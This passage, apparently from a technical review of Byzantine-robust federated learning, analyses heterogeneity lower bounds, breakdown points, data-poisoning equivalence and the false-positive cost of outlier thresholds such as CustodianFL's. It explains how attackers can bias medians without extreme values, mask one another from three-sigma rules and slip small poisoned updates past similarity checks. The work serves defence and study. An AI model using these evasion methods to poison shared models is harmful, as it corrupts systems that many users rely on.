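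$$c\,\delta\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}\Big(c\,\delta + \frac1n\Big)} + \frac{L\Delta}{T},$$

where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule, $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the starting model is than the best one. A hundred times as many rounds cuts the second term to a tenth and the third to a hundredth, but leaves the first as it was. The clients do the averaging through momentum, which means that each sends a running average of its gradients. The method in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* also uses momentum, with the same outcome: gradient noise raises the number of rounds it needs, while data differences set the error that remains at the end.

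Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Distributed Learning* that if all clients hold the same kind of data, Byzantine clients can do harm only by exploiting gradient noise. Variance reduction takes that opportunity away, but it helps little if the data differ.

Ordinary dropout noise also averages out, but the shift from an unusual drop rate remains and counts towards $\zeta^2$. Averaging over rounds also requires clients to participate more than once, and a phone may participate only once.

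### A small bias in every round

Attackers can exploit the spread among honest values to shift the median without sending anything extreme. Suppose 100 clients each send one number. The 80 honest values follow a normal distribution around the true gradient with standard deviation $s$, and the 20 attackers all send values above the median. The 50 values below the median are then all honest, so the median exceeds 50/80 = 62.5% of the honest values. In a normal distribution, this puts the median $0.32s$ above the true gradient.

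This is the largest bias that 20% contamination can cause in a median, and attackers can cause it without sending large values. Any values above 0.32 have the same effect, and 37.5% of honest clients also send values above 0.32.

A bias of $0.32s$ looks harmless in one round. The median's random error with 80 honest clients is about $0.14s$. Random errors partly cancel over rounds, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total from a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The table gives the totals in units of $s$, assuming that the honest values vary independently from round to round and that nothing pushes the model back.

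| Rounds | Accumulated bias | Typical accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 32 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 14 |

In the two-worlds example, the true gradient grows as the model drifts away from the optimum. Training stalls when the true gradient reaches length $0.32s$ and cancels the bias. In a neural network, the gradient need not grow this way. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks on systems with IID data that add a small, consistent bias at each step. The bias is hard to detect in any one round, but it accumulates and eventually makes training diverge.

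At the stalling point the squared gradient is about $0.10s^2$. If the whole spread comes from data differences, so that $s^2 = \zeta^2$, this is twice the theorem's figure of $0.05\zeta^2$ for $\delta = 0.2$. With 10% contamination, the median's squared bias is $0.020s^2$, below the theorem's $0.025\zeta^2$. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some problems are this hard. In those problems a few honest clients sit far from all the others, and a normal distribution has very few such clients. How much an attacker can hide therefore depends on the shape of the honest clients' distribution as well as its spread.

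The median can go wrong without an attacker when the honest values are lopsided. If 51 clients send +1 and 50 send −1, the mean is about 0.01 and the median is 1. Karimireddy and colleagues saw this effect on handwritten digits when they made some classes much rarer than others and split the data by class. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4%. Larger minibatches can fix a similar failure on IID data, where noise causes it, but here they did not make the clients' gradients more alike.

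### A breakdown point below one half

The lower bound assumes that one number, $\zeta^2$, limits the differences between clients at every possible setting of the weights. Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even in ordinary least-squares regression. In their example one client's gradient is $w$ and the other's is always 0. The mean gradient is $w/2$ and the variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They use a looser condition, called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the differences grow with the common gradient. With $H$ as the set of honest clients, it requires for every $w$ that

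$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2.$$

The regression example satisfies this condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. If $B = 0$, it reduces to the earlier condition, with $G^2$ in place of $\zeta^2$.

With $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error on all problems of this kind unless

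$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This limit is the breakdown point. Below it, the error that an algorithm can guarantee, measured as the gap in $F$ between its final model and the best one, is still at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of $F$. The last two columns of the table give the middle factor for two shares of Byzantine clients.

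| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Largest $f$ when $n = 100$ | Factor at 5% | Factor at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.059 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.10 | No finite guarantee |

Even one attacker among ten clients can be too many, because honest clients' updates may not favor any value of the weight. Suppose one client sends gradients that move the weight toward 0, another sends gradients that move it toward $z$, and the other eight always send a gradient of 0 because their errors do not depend on the weight. The correct weight is $z$ if the first client is lying and 0 if the second is. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it cannot tell which client is lying. The attacker can make $z$ as large as it likes, so the error can be arbitrarily large too.

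In the example, $B^2 = 8$. If the honest client with a preference sends $g$ and the eight others send 0, their mean is $g/9$ and their variance is $\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac89\,g^2$, eight times the squared mean. In general, with $f$ clients on each side and $n - 2f$ indifferent ones, this ratio is $B^2 = (n-2f)/f$, which rearranges to $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$. The proof by Allouah and colleagues gives the indifferent clients nearly flat errors instead of exactly flat ones. A phone keyboard might come close to this, since people who never type a certain word have almost no effect on weights that matter only for that word.

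Experiments also suggest that the share of attackers a server can tolerate is below one half. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and added between one and nine attackers. They mixed each update with its nearest neighbours to make aggregation more robust, then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four rules consistently failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. This doesn't prove that every rule would fail, but the old limit of one half gave no reason to expect failure at such a low share of attackers.

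The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ limits the share of attackers that an algorithm can be guaranteed to tolerate on every problem that meets the condition. It is not the share at which a particular system collapses, because the same clients can satisfy the condition with several pairs of $G$ and $B$. Over the range of weights that training visits, a larger $G$ often allows a smaller $B$. Allouah and colleagues showed that robust gradient descent reaches an error of the best possible order, although the guarantees for existing aggregation rules stop at a smaller share of attackers than $1/(2+B^2)$.

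The share of attackers can also be much higher in one round than in the whole population. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks five at random, attackers form a majority in about 5% of rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that training can still be robust when only some clients take part in each round. The method clips gradient differences, which caps how far a bad round can move the model. The work lists more realistic Byzantine robustness as a topic for future research.

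### Models that can fit every client

The remaining error disappears if $G = 0$. Every honest client's gradient is then zero wherever the common gradient is zero, so one model is ideal for all of them. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this holds when the model is sufficiently overparameterised, meaning it has more than enough weights to fit all the training data.

The two-worlds example had no such model, since a single weight cannot be both 0 and 10. A second weight makes one possible. If the tenth client's examples have a feature $x = 1$, everyone else's have $x = 0$, and the model predicts $w_1 + w_2x$, then setting $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 10$ suits all ten clients. If the tenth client is lying, this setting is still perfect for the other nine, because $w_2$ doesn't affect their predictions. The server therefore no longer needs to determine whether the tenth client is honest.

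Training also gets easier to defend as it proceeds, because honest gradients shrink towards zero together and a malicious update large enough to do damage increasingly stands out. With the noise averaged away, the variance-to-norm ratio then stays below $B$ instead of growing without limit near the optimum.

If the tenth client is malicious, however, the extra weight lets it make the final model predict 10 whenever $x = 1$, as the attacker intended. The honest clients' average error does not change, because none of them holds such an input. A model with enough capacity to fit every honest client may therefore also have enough to learn a backdoor. The theorem covers only average error, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem.

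Their guarantee also requires clients to be very similar, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$. For the geometric median, the smallest $c$ their proof gives is 16. With 10% Byzantine clients, $B^2$ must then be below about 0.01, so a typical honest gradient may differ from the common gradient by no more than a tenth of the common gradient's length. Much of this strictness comes from the constants in the proof. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, an ideal aggregation rule would allow any $B^2$ below 8 with the same share of Byzantine clients.

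Karimireddy and colleagues tested the idea by widening the layers of their digit network. They used 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, sorted the images by label and aggregated with the geometric median. Their estimate of $B^2$ fell as the network grew, and the wider networks reached a lower training error despite the attackers. These results support the argument, but digits are a favourable case because people agree on what each one looks like.

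When honest clients label the same data differently, their gradients conflict however large the model is. Suppose two clients hold the same sentence, and only the first labels it abusive. If the model outputs a probability $p$ that the sentence is abusive, the gradient of the usual logistic loss with respect to the model's score is $p - 1$ for the first client and $p$ for the second. The best compromise is $p = 0.5$, where the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. These cancel on average, but neither client's gradient vanishes unless the model also takes the client's identity as an input. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, call it very unrealistic to assume that honest users agree on every label in content moderation or language processing.

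Dropout can also prevent a perfect common fit because, as the previous section described, it adds a penalty that depends on each client's inputs. Even if the full network fits every example exactly, this penalty can still pull clients with different inputs in different directions. The network that Karimireddy and colleagues widened had two dropout layers, so the fall in $B^2$ need not mean that $G$ reached zero.

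### Honest training on false data

The liar in world two can make up the gradient $w - 10$ without any data, or it can fill its dataset with 10s and train exactly as the server asked. Both methods produce the same updates, but a check that the client trained correctly would catch only the first.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that under certain conditions data poisoning can do everything that model poisoning with made-up gradients can. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that data poisoning looks like the weaker threat because model poisoning can do everything that data poisoning can.

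Their proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $i$ keeps its own model $\theta_i$ and a penalty ties it to the shared model $w$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i F_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\sum_i\lVert w - \theta_i\rVert^2.$$

The theorem assumes that the errors are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that any client who supplies enough data consistent with some model will recover that model, up to a small error. If an attacker can steer $w$ to a chosen target by sending made-up gradients that converge, then some dataset would also bring $w$ as close to that target as the attacker wants. This is because converging gradients have the same final effect as fixing the attacker's model at some $\theta_i$, and honest training on enough data labelled by that fixed model learns nearly the same $\theta_i$.

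In the toy round from the first section, client C needed an update of +42 to move the shared weight from 10 to 20. Honest training would have produced the same update if both of C's examples had been 94, because $0.5 \times (94 - 10) = 42$. But if the server knows that real examples lie between 0 and 20, it also knows that one step of honest training can give an update of at most +5. It can then reject anything larger, which means C can move the shared weight only to 12.6.

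Farhadkhani and colleagues found a similar protection in their setting. The squared penalty above puts no upper limit on a client's pull on $w$. Replacing it with a smoothed version of the unsquared distance, $\lambda\sqrt{1+\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert^2}$, caps the pull at $\lambda$, and in their experiments this stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily. The cap works against both kinds of poisoning because it limits each client's influence without requiring the server to decide who is honest.

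The equivalence is weaker for the neural networks that most federated systems train, because their loss functions are not convex. The theorem also covers only the result of training, not each round. Unlike an attacker that fixes its dataset in advance, one that makes up its updates can respond to every new version of the model. Clients may also be unable to supply as much data as the proof requires, although Farhadkhani and colleagues report that their attack needed very few examples in practice.

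Where the equivalence holds, limits proved for Byzantine clients carry over to data poisoning, including the result that any robust algorithm becomes more vulnerable as honest clients' data become more varied. A data poisoner can also defend itself more easily than a Byzantine client because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, it can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it ran every computation correctly. Cryptographic signatures would show who supplied the data but not whether they labelled it sincerely. In content moderation, where no ground truth exists, the poisoner can claim that the labels are its real opinion, and a server that removes it as an outlier may be silencing a minority view.

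## What the overlap does to detection thresholds

If the suspicion scores of honest and poisoning clients overlap, any threshold will flag some honest clients, miss some poisoning ones, or do both.

Suppose honest clients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoning clients' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest clients and catches about 75% of poisoning clients. If differences in the clients' data double both standard deviations but the gap stays at 3, the server has to raise the threshold to 4.65 to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. It then catches only about 20% of poisoning clients.

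How many of the flagged clients are guilty also depends on how common attackers are. The table assumes 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious.

| Standard deviation | Threshold | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 43% |
| 2 | 4.65 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 6.3 | 121 | 5% |

In the last row, the spread has doubled but the server has kept its old threshold. It still catches most of the attackers, but 19 out of 20 clients it flags are benign.

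Experiments often use a far higher proportion of attackers than this, which makes the detector look better than it is. If 400 of the 1,000 clients were malicious, the detector in the middle row would still miss four-fifths of them, but 93% of the clients it flagged would be malicious.

### The best that any threshold can do

Whatever its design, a detector flags some set of scores. Its true-positive rate is the probability that a poisoning client's score falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for an honest client. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. It follows that

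$$\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{poisoned scores}, \text{honest scores}).$$

For two normal curves with the same standard deviation and means $d$ standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under a standard normal curve to the left of $x$. This gives 0.87 for $d = 3$ and 0.55 for $d = 1.5$. This distance is the largest possible gap between the share of poisoning clients the server flags and the share of honest clients it flags. The server achieves that gap by putting the threshold halfway between the two means. At $d = 1.5$, that threshold flags 77% of poisoning clients and 23% of honest ones.

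A better score can help only up to a point, because the same inequality holds for the updates themselves, and no score computed from them can separate the two groups better than the full updates do. If poisoned updates follow the same distribution as honest ones, the distance between the two distributions is zero, and the detector flags poisoning clients at the same rate as honest ones.

Where to put the threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) asks developers to weigh the cost of excluding a legitimate client against the risk from an undetected attacker. In the normal model, this comparison has an exact answer. Let $\pi$ be the share of clients that are malicious, $c_F$ the cost of a false flag and $c_M$ the cost of a miss. The cheapest threshold, in standard deviations above the honest mean, is

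$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}.$$

With $d = 3$ and 1% of clients malicious, the halfway threshold is best only if missing an attacker is 99 times as harmful as flagging an honest client. Choosing a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate implicitly assumes that missing an attacker is about 8 times as harmful.

### Testing the same clients again and again

If a test has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent from round to round, an honest client tested in every round has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of being flagged at least once in 100 rounds. A server that expelled clients after a single flag would therefore lose most of its honest ones.

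The server could lower the false-flag rate to 0.01% per round, which keeps an honest client's chance of being flagged over 100 rounds at 1%. The threshold would then sit 3.72 standard deviations above the honest mean. In any one round, the server would catch 24% of poisoning clients with the original spread and 1.3% with the doubled spread.

Averaging each client's scores over many rounds has the same limit as averaging its gradients: it reduces within-client noise but not the effect of the client's data. The score of client $i$ in round $t$ is roughly

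$$S_{i,t} = a_i + e_{i,t},$$

where $a_i$ is a lasting offset due to its data and $e_{i,t}$ is fresh noise. The average over $T$ rounds has variance $\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)/T$. In the doubled-spread example the total variance is 4. Suppose that 1 of this is noise and 3 comes from lasting offsets, and that a poisoning client adds 3 to its score in every round. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the averages has fallen only from 2 to 1.73, and the server catches 28% of poisoning clients instead of 20%. More rounds would barely help. Without the offsets, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1 and the server would catch practically all of them.

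The offsets also change which honest clients get flagged. Honest clients still average one flag per 100 rounds, but only about 11% of them now get any in that time, at about nine each. An honest client with a typical offset almost never crosses the threshold, while one whose offset is three standard deviations above average crosses it in 71% of rounds. Requiring three flags before expelling a client would therefore do little to protect honest clients with unusual data, and they would be most of the honest clients expelled.

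### Who gets excluded

A low average false-positive rate can hide the loss of important data. Suppose ten hospitals among 990 honest clients hold the only examples of a rare disease, and those examples give their updates the highest anomaly scores. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag all ten hospitals and almost no other honest clients, removing the disease from the training data.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues, who found that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups. Excluded clients can end up with a worse model, and *Fairness in Federated Learning* also lists damage to their reputation, exclusion from future tasks and lost payments, all of which may discourage clients from taking part.

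Exclusion can also reinforce itself, because the longer the server leaves a client out, the more unusual that client's updates may look. In the previous section's example, the best weight was 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth. If the server drops the tenth client, the weight moves to 0 and the other nine gradients shrink to 0, while the tenth client would still send −10.

Rules that remove a set number of clients per round are especially likely to discard honest ones. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that the number has to be high because the server doesn't know how many attackers exist and random selection puts more of them in some rounds than in others. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 30 clients per round. The average round has three attackers, but the server must remove seven clients to account for every attacker in 99% of rounds.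 Even if it always removed the attackers first, it would discard about four honest clients in an average round, or 15% of the honest clients in that round. If the same honest clients look unusual every time, they may never contribute to the model. In their own comparison, Valadi and colleagues had MultiKrum remove half of the clients in each round.

Valadi and colleagues' alternative, FedVal, weights each client by how well its model performs on a small validation set, and gives extra weight to progress on labels where the shared model lags. It raised accuracy on under-represented labels from 32% to 53%, and recall for under-represented features from 19% to 50%. The method requires the server to know which groups to protect. For the census-income data, they added the recall for particular groups to the score.

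Some systems deliberately enlarge the updates of clients for which the model performs poorly. In $q$-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by $F_i^q$, where $F_i$ is its current average error. With $q = 1$, a client with three times the usual error sends an update three times as long, other things being equal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that an update's length alone doesn't show whether it was scaled legitimately or an attacker multiplied it by three.

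Their detector, also called FUSE, therefore checks both an update's scale and whether honest data could have produced its direction. Across four benchmarks, it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high errors. But these tests suited FUSE because it was set to reject exactly four clients per round, and each attacked round had four attackers and ten honest clients. With this setting, it rejected one honest client for each attacker it missed, and it would reject four honest clients in a round without attackers.

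### Thresholds computed from the current round

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, but it fails when the spread of scores changes, as in the last row of the first table. A server can instead estimate the spread from the scores it has just received. The usual version flags any score more than three standard deviations above the mean, but the suspect update's own score affects both the mean and the standard deviation.

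Suppose $n - 1$ clients score 0 and one scores $x$. The mean is $x/n$ and the sample standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$, so the outlier lies

$$\frac{x - x/n}{x/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

standard deviations above the mean. The value of $x$ cancels. With ten clients the result is 2.85, the most that any score among ten can reach, so a three-sigma rule never flags anyone, however extreme the attack. It takes at least 11 clients for a flag to be possible.

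Several attackers are even harder to detect because they mask one another. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers with the same high score and the rest share a low one, each attacker lies $\sqrt{(n-1)(n-f)/(nf)}$ standard deviations above the mean. With four attackers among ten clients, each is only 1.16 standard deviations above it.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid this problem, because a minority of extreme scores can't move them far. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. The table compares the two rules on two invented rounds of ten clients.

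| Scores | Highest score, in sample standard deviations above the mean | Highest score, in scaled MADs above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and an attacker at 50 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and three honest clients with rare data at 20 | 1.4 | 12.8 |

With a cutoff of 3, the median rule flags the attacker that the mean rule misses. But it also flags all three honest clients in the other round, while the mean rule flags none of them. A rule that resists distortion by a minority of attackers also ignores a minority of honest clients when it estimates the normal range. If more than half of the clients have nearly identical data, the median absolute deviation (MAD) can become so small that even mild differences cross the threshold.

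Instead of applying a cutoff, the server can cluster the updates and flag the smaller or more distant group. This can catch attackers that send similar updates, but an algorithm set to find two groups will return two even when nobody attacks, and those groups may be urban and rural clients.

*FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions to make such mistakes less likely. It detects poisoned data in a federation that trains a model to recognise counterfeit computer chips. Each client runs its images through a fixed network and sends the resulting embeddings to a separate authentication server. The server mixes them with embeddings from a trusted dataset and splits each class into two clusters. The server treats a cluster as suspicious if the cluster is compact, lies far from the clean data and consists mostly of the client's examples. An honest client's examples of a chip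 type missing from the trusted dataset could meet all three conditions.

### CustodianFL

CustodianFL looks for outliers only when there is some sign of an attack, to avoid flagging honest clients. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version of the method, and a 2026 workshop paper with the same title (Han, Wu and colleagues) presented CustodianFL.

In each round, the server first computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and two others: the previous global model and the model the same client sent last time. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If every similarity is at least $\gamma$, the server aggregates all the models as usual. If any similarity is below $\gamma$, or if this is the first round, the server applies a distance filter. The filter removes every client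 whose model is farther than $\mu + \lambda\sigma$ from the previous global model, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and sample standard deviation of the clients' distances from that model in that round.

Running the filter only when the similarity check flags a client should prevent many false positives, provided the check rarely gives false alarms. But a single client falling below $\gamma$ is enough to trigger the filter. If each of ten honest clients has an independent 1% chance of falling below $\gamma$, the server will run the filter in about 9.6% of attack-free rounds.

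Han and colleagues call the filter a three-sigma rule, but their default is $\lambda = 0.5$, which worked best among the values they tried from 0.5 to 3. A low threshold was necessary because 40% of the clients in that test were malicious, and with ten clients no threshold above 1.16 standard deviations can catch all four attackers. Against random changes to the weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ caught every malicious submission without removing any honest ones. The filter can keep every honest submission at such a low threshold if the attackers' scores are extreme enough to pull the mean above all the honest scores.

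The same setting could do a lot of harm without an attack. If ten honest scores follow a normal curve, about 31% of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so a false alarm in the similarity check would cost about three honest clients their place in the round. The theorem in Han and colleagues' paper offers little reassurance. It bounds the probability that the filter removes an honest client by

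$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}e^{-\lambda^2/2},$$

which is 0.15% at $\lambda = 3$ but 70% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

The bound also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes this a fair approximation for non-IID data, especially with at least 30 clients. But that theorem applies to averages of many independent quantities, so adding clients doesn't make their individual scores normally distributed. If the clients fall into two groups with different data, a larger sample will only make the two groups clearer.

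For label flipping, a form of data poisoning, they raised $\lambda$ to 2, with one attacker among ten clients. They call this a tighter boundary, although a higher $\lambda$ removes fewer clients. At $\lambda = 3$, the filter could not have caught the attacker.

The similarity check can miss small poisoned updates. Han and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.5$ gave the right answer at least 93% of the time, but they tested it on random changes to the weights and on model replacement, an attack that tries to replace the global model with a poisoned one. The cosine similarity between a client's model and the old global model falls below 0.5 only when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, which requires an update at least 87% as long as the global model's weight vector. A smaller poisoned update passes this comparison whatever its direction.

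The 2023 paper's main method assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence. The 2026 paper considers attackers that can observe the defence, and its server compares clients with a MultiKrum estimate from the current round instead of the previous global model, which every client has seen. In tests with 10 and 30 clients, 40% of them malicious, accuracy stayed close to the attack-free level. Clients can also verify that the server applied the rules correctly, using a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal other clients' models. The proof takes 33 seconds to generate for a small image network and 3 milliseconds to check. It would not help a client that was removed because of a bad threshold if the server applied that threshold correctly.

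### Comparing clients with their own past

Part of CustodianFL's similarity check uses a separate baseline for each client, which helps with non-IID data because it removes each client's lasting offset. In the doubled-spread example, if the server subtracts each client's average score over 25 earlier rounds from its current score, the offsets cancel and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.02. If a client turns malicious after those 25 rounds, the server catches it 73% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate, almost as often as if all clients held the same kind of data.

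If the client was malicious from the start, its baseline already includes the extra 3 points. Subtracting the baseline removes them along with the offset, so the server flags the client only 1% of the time, as often as an honest one. A baseline also can't help with a client that takes part only once. CustodianFL falls back on the global model for such clients, which brings back the problem of unusual data. And an honest client's baseline goes out of date when its data change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

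### Calibrating on clean rounds

A server can also collect scores from rounds it believes are clean and set the threshold at a high percentile. This works even if the scores aren't normally distributed, but it takes many scores. If the server has 100 independent scores from honest clients and uses the largest as its threshold, there is a 37% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 scores. The scores should come from different clients, because 100 rounds with the same ten clients provide only ten client offsets.

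The rounds must also be clean, because if attackers took part in them, the server will set a threshold that accepts the attackers' scores. A trusted dataset avoids that risk. Lodge and colleagues use one to set a cutoff at, for example, the 99th percentile of distances among clean embeddings. The share of a client's examples beyond the cutoff is one part of its suspicion score.

In an experiment with 50 clients, five added faint scratches to all their images. These five always had the highest suspicion scores, and no honest client was flagged. When the attackers altered only half of their images, one attacker's score overlapped with those of the honest clients. Zero false positives among 45 honest clients is encouraging, but even if the clients are independent, that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. Lodge and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data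 may narrow the margin between poisoned and honest clients, and they leave thresholds that adapt to such data for future work.

### Why thresholds have to move

A threshold that works in round 10 may be useless in round 500. Suppose the score is an update's distance from the average, honest distances have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 12.3. If the server later cuts the learning rate to a tenth, the honest distances shrink to about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker could then send an update at a distance of 5, which is 40 standard deviations above the honest mean, without crossing the threshold. Gradients that shrink as the model improves have a similar effect. Early rounds pose the opposite problem. Han and colleagues note that honest models vary a lot then because of non-IID data and random initial weights.

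Whether an honest client with rare data stands out may also depend on how many similar clients are in the same round. If 5% of clients hold some rare kind of data and the server picks ten clients at random, about 60% of rounds will have no such client, 32% will have one, and 9% will have two or more.

El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, measured how the best threshold changes with the split of data across clients, but for a different problem. In their setting, the clients are honest and the server may cheat by aggregating only a few targeted clients so that their models overfit and leak private data. Each client plants a small signal in its own update and checks how much of it remains in the model the server returns. If the server averages everyone's updates, the signal should fade. The results are only an analogy for a server that looks for poisoning clients, but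 in both cases it is hard to choose a threshold because honest behaviour varies.

The experiments covered three kinds of signal (flipped labels, a backdoor trigger, and a secret pattern, or fingerprint, added to the weights) with 20 clients on MNIST digits. The table shows some of the thresholds that worked best at different values of the Dirichlet $\alpha$. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images.

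| Test | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, backdoor trigger, one client targeted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| MNIST, flipped labels, several clients targeted | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| EuroSAT, flipped labels, several clients targeted | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

As $\alpha$ increased, the best threshold rose on MNIST in both of these tests, but on EuroSAT it fell by a factor of ten and then returned to its starting value. A client therefore couldn't determine the right threshold from its federation's $\alpha$ alone.

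El Mestari and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With one client targeted, the flipped-label test scored 0.84 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.0 at the higher values. With several clients targeted, the backdoor test scored 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the fingerprint test rose from 0.66 to 0.95 as the data became more even. With only one client targeted, the fingerprint score stayed near 0.50 at every $\alpha$, and they suspect the cause was the threshold rather than the data.

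These scores are probably optimistic. The main text describes the thresholds as fixed, but the figure captions and the appendix show that each score uses the best threshold for its value of $\alpha$. A client in a real federation could not choose its threshold that way, because it would not know which rounds were attacks. For the fingerprint test on MNIST at $\alpha = 0.1$, the best threshold was −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity. If the test used cosine similarity, the client was raising an alarm practically every time. Constant alarms give an F1 score of 0.67 when half the cases are attacks, which is close to the 0.66 reported with several clients targeted.

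Unusual data can cause false alarms here as well. If a client's data is unlike any other client's, nothing in the average counteracts the planted signal, so an honest server's model may seem to favour that client. El Mestari and colleagues suggest that clients divide their scores by the variance they saw in recent rounds, so that the threshold adapts to local conditions. A server could do the same with its clients' scores, although an attack during those rounds would inflate the variance and make later attacks harder to detect. El Mestari and colleagues also propose that clients with similar label mixes find one another privately and set their thresholds together. A server could similarly compare each client only with others that hold similar data, but it would have to trust clients' reports about their data, and a group of attackers could claim to resemble one another.

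## Experiments that reduce honest variation before averaging

When honest updates differ too much for a threshold to be reliable, the clients or the server can try to reduce the differences before aggregation. Karimireddy and colleagues showed in experiments on handwritten digits how much these differences can reduce accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Copying, IID | Copying, non-IID |
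|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

In the runs without an attacker, 20 honest clients trained on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Any accuracy gap between a robust rule and the plain average in these runs therefore measures the harm the rule does by ignoring honest clients. With IID data, the gap was at most about one percentage point. With data split by class, the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits.

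In the copying runs, all digits were equally common, and 5 of the 25 clients repeated one honest client's updates. Every update came from honest training, so the only fault was that one client's update counted six times. This did little harm with IID data, where the copied update resembled the others, but with non-IID data Krum's accuracy was only 37.33%. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy in one experiment and about 93% in the other, so accuracies are comparable only within each experiment.

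Krum did badly because it selects the update closest to its neighbours. With 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. If all honest updates are the same squared distance $D$ apart, an ordinary client scores $18D$. The client that the attackers copy has five neighbours at distance zero and scores $13D$, so Krum selects its update. Under plain averaging, the copies only raise that client's weight from 5%, its share among the 20 honest clients, to 24%. A server could check for identical updates, because honest clients with random minibatches practically never send them, but it could not identify the original among the six.

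Centred clipping had the highest accuracy of the robust rules in all four settings. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced it. The rule starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_i (u_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\Big).$$

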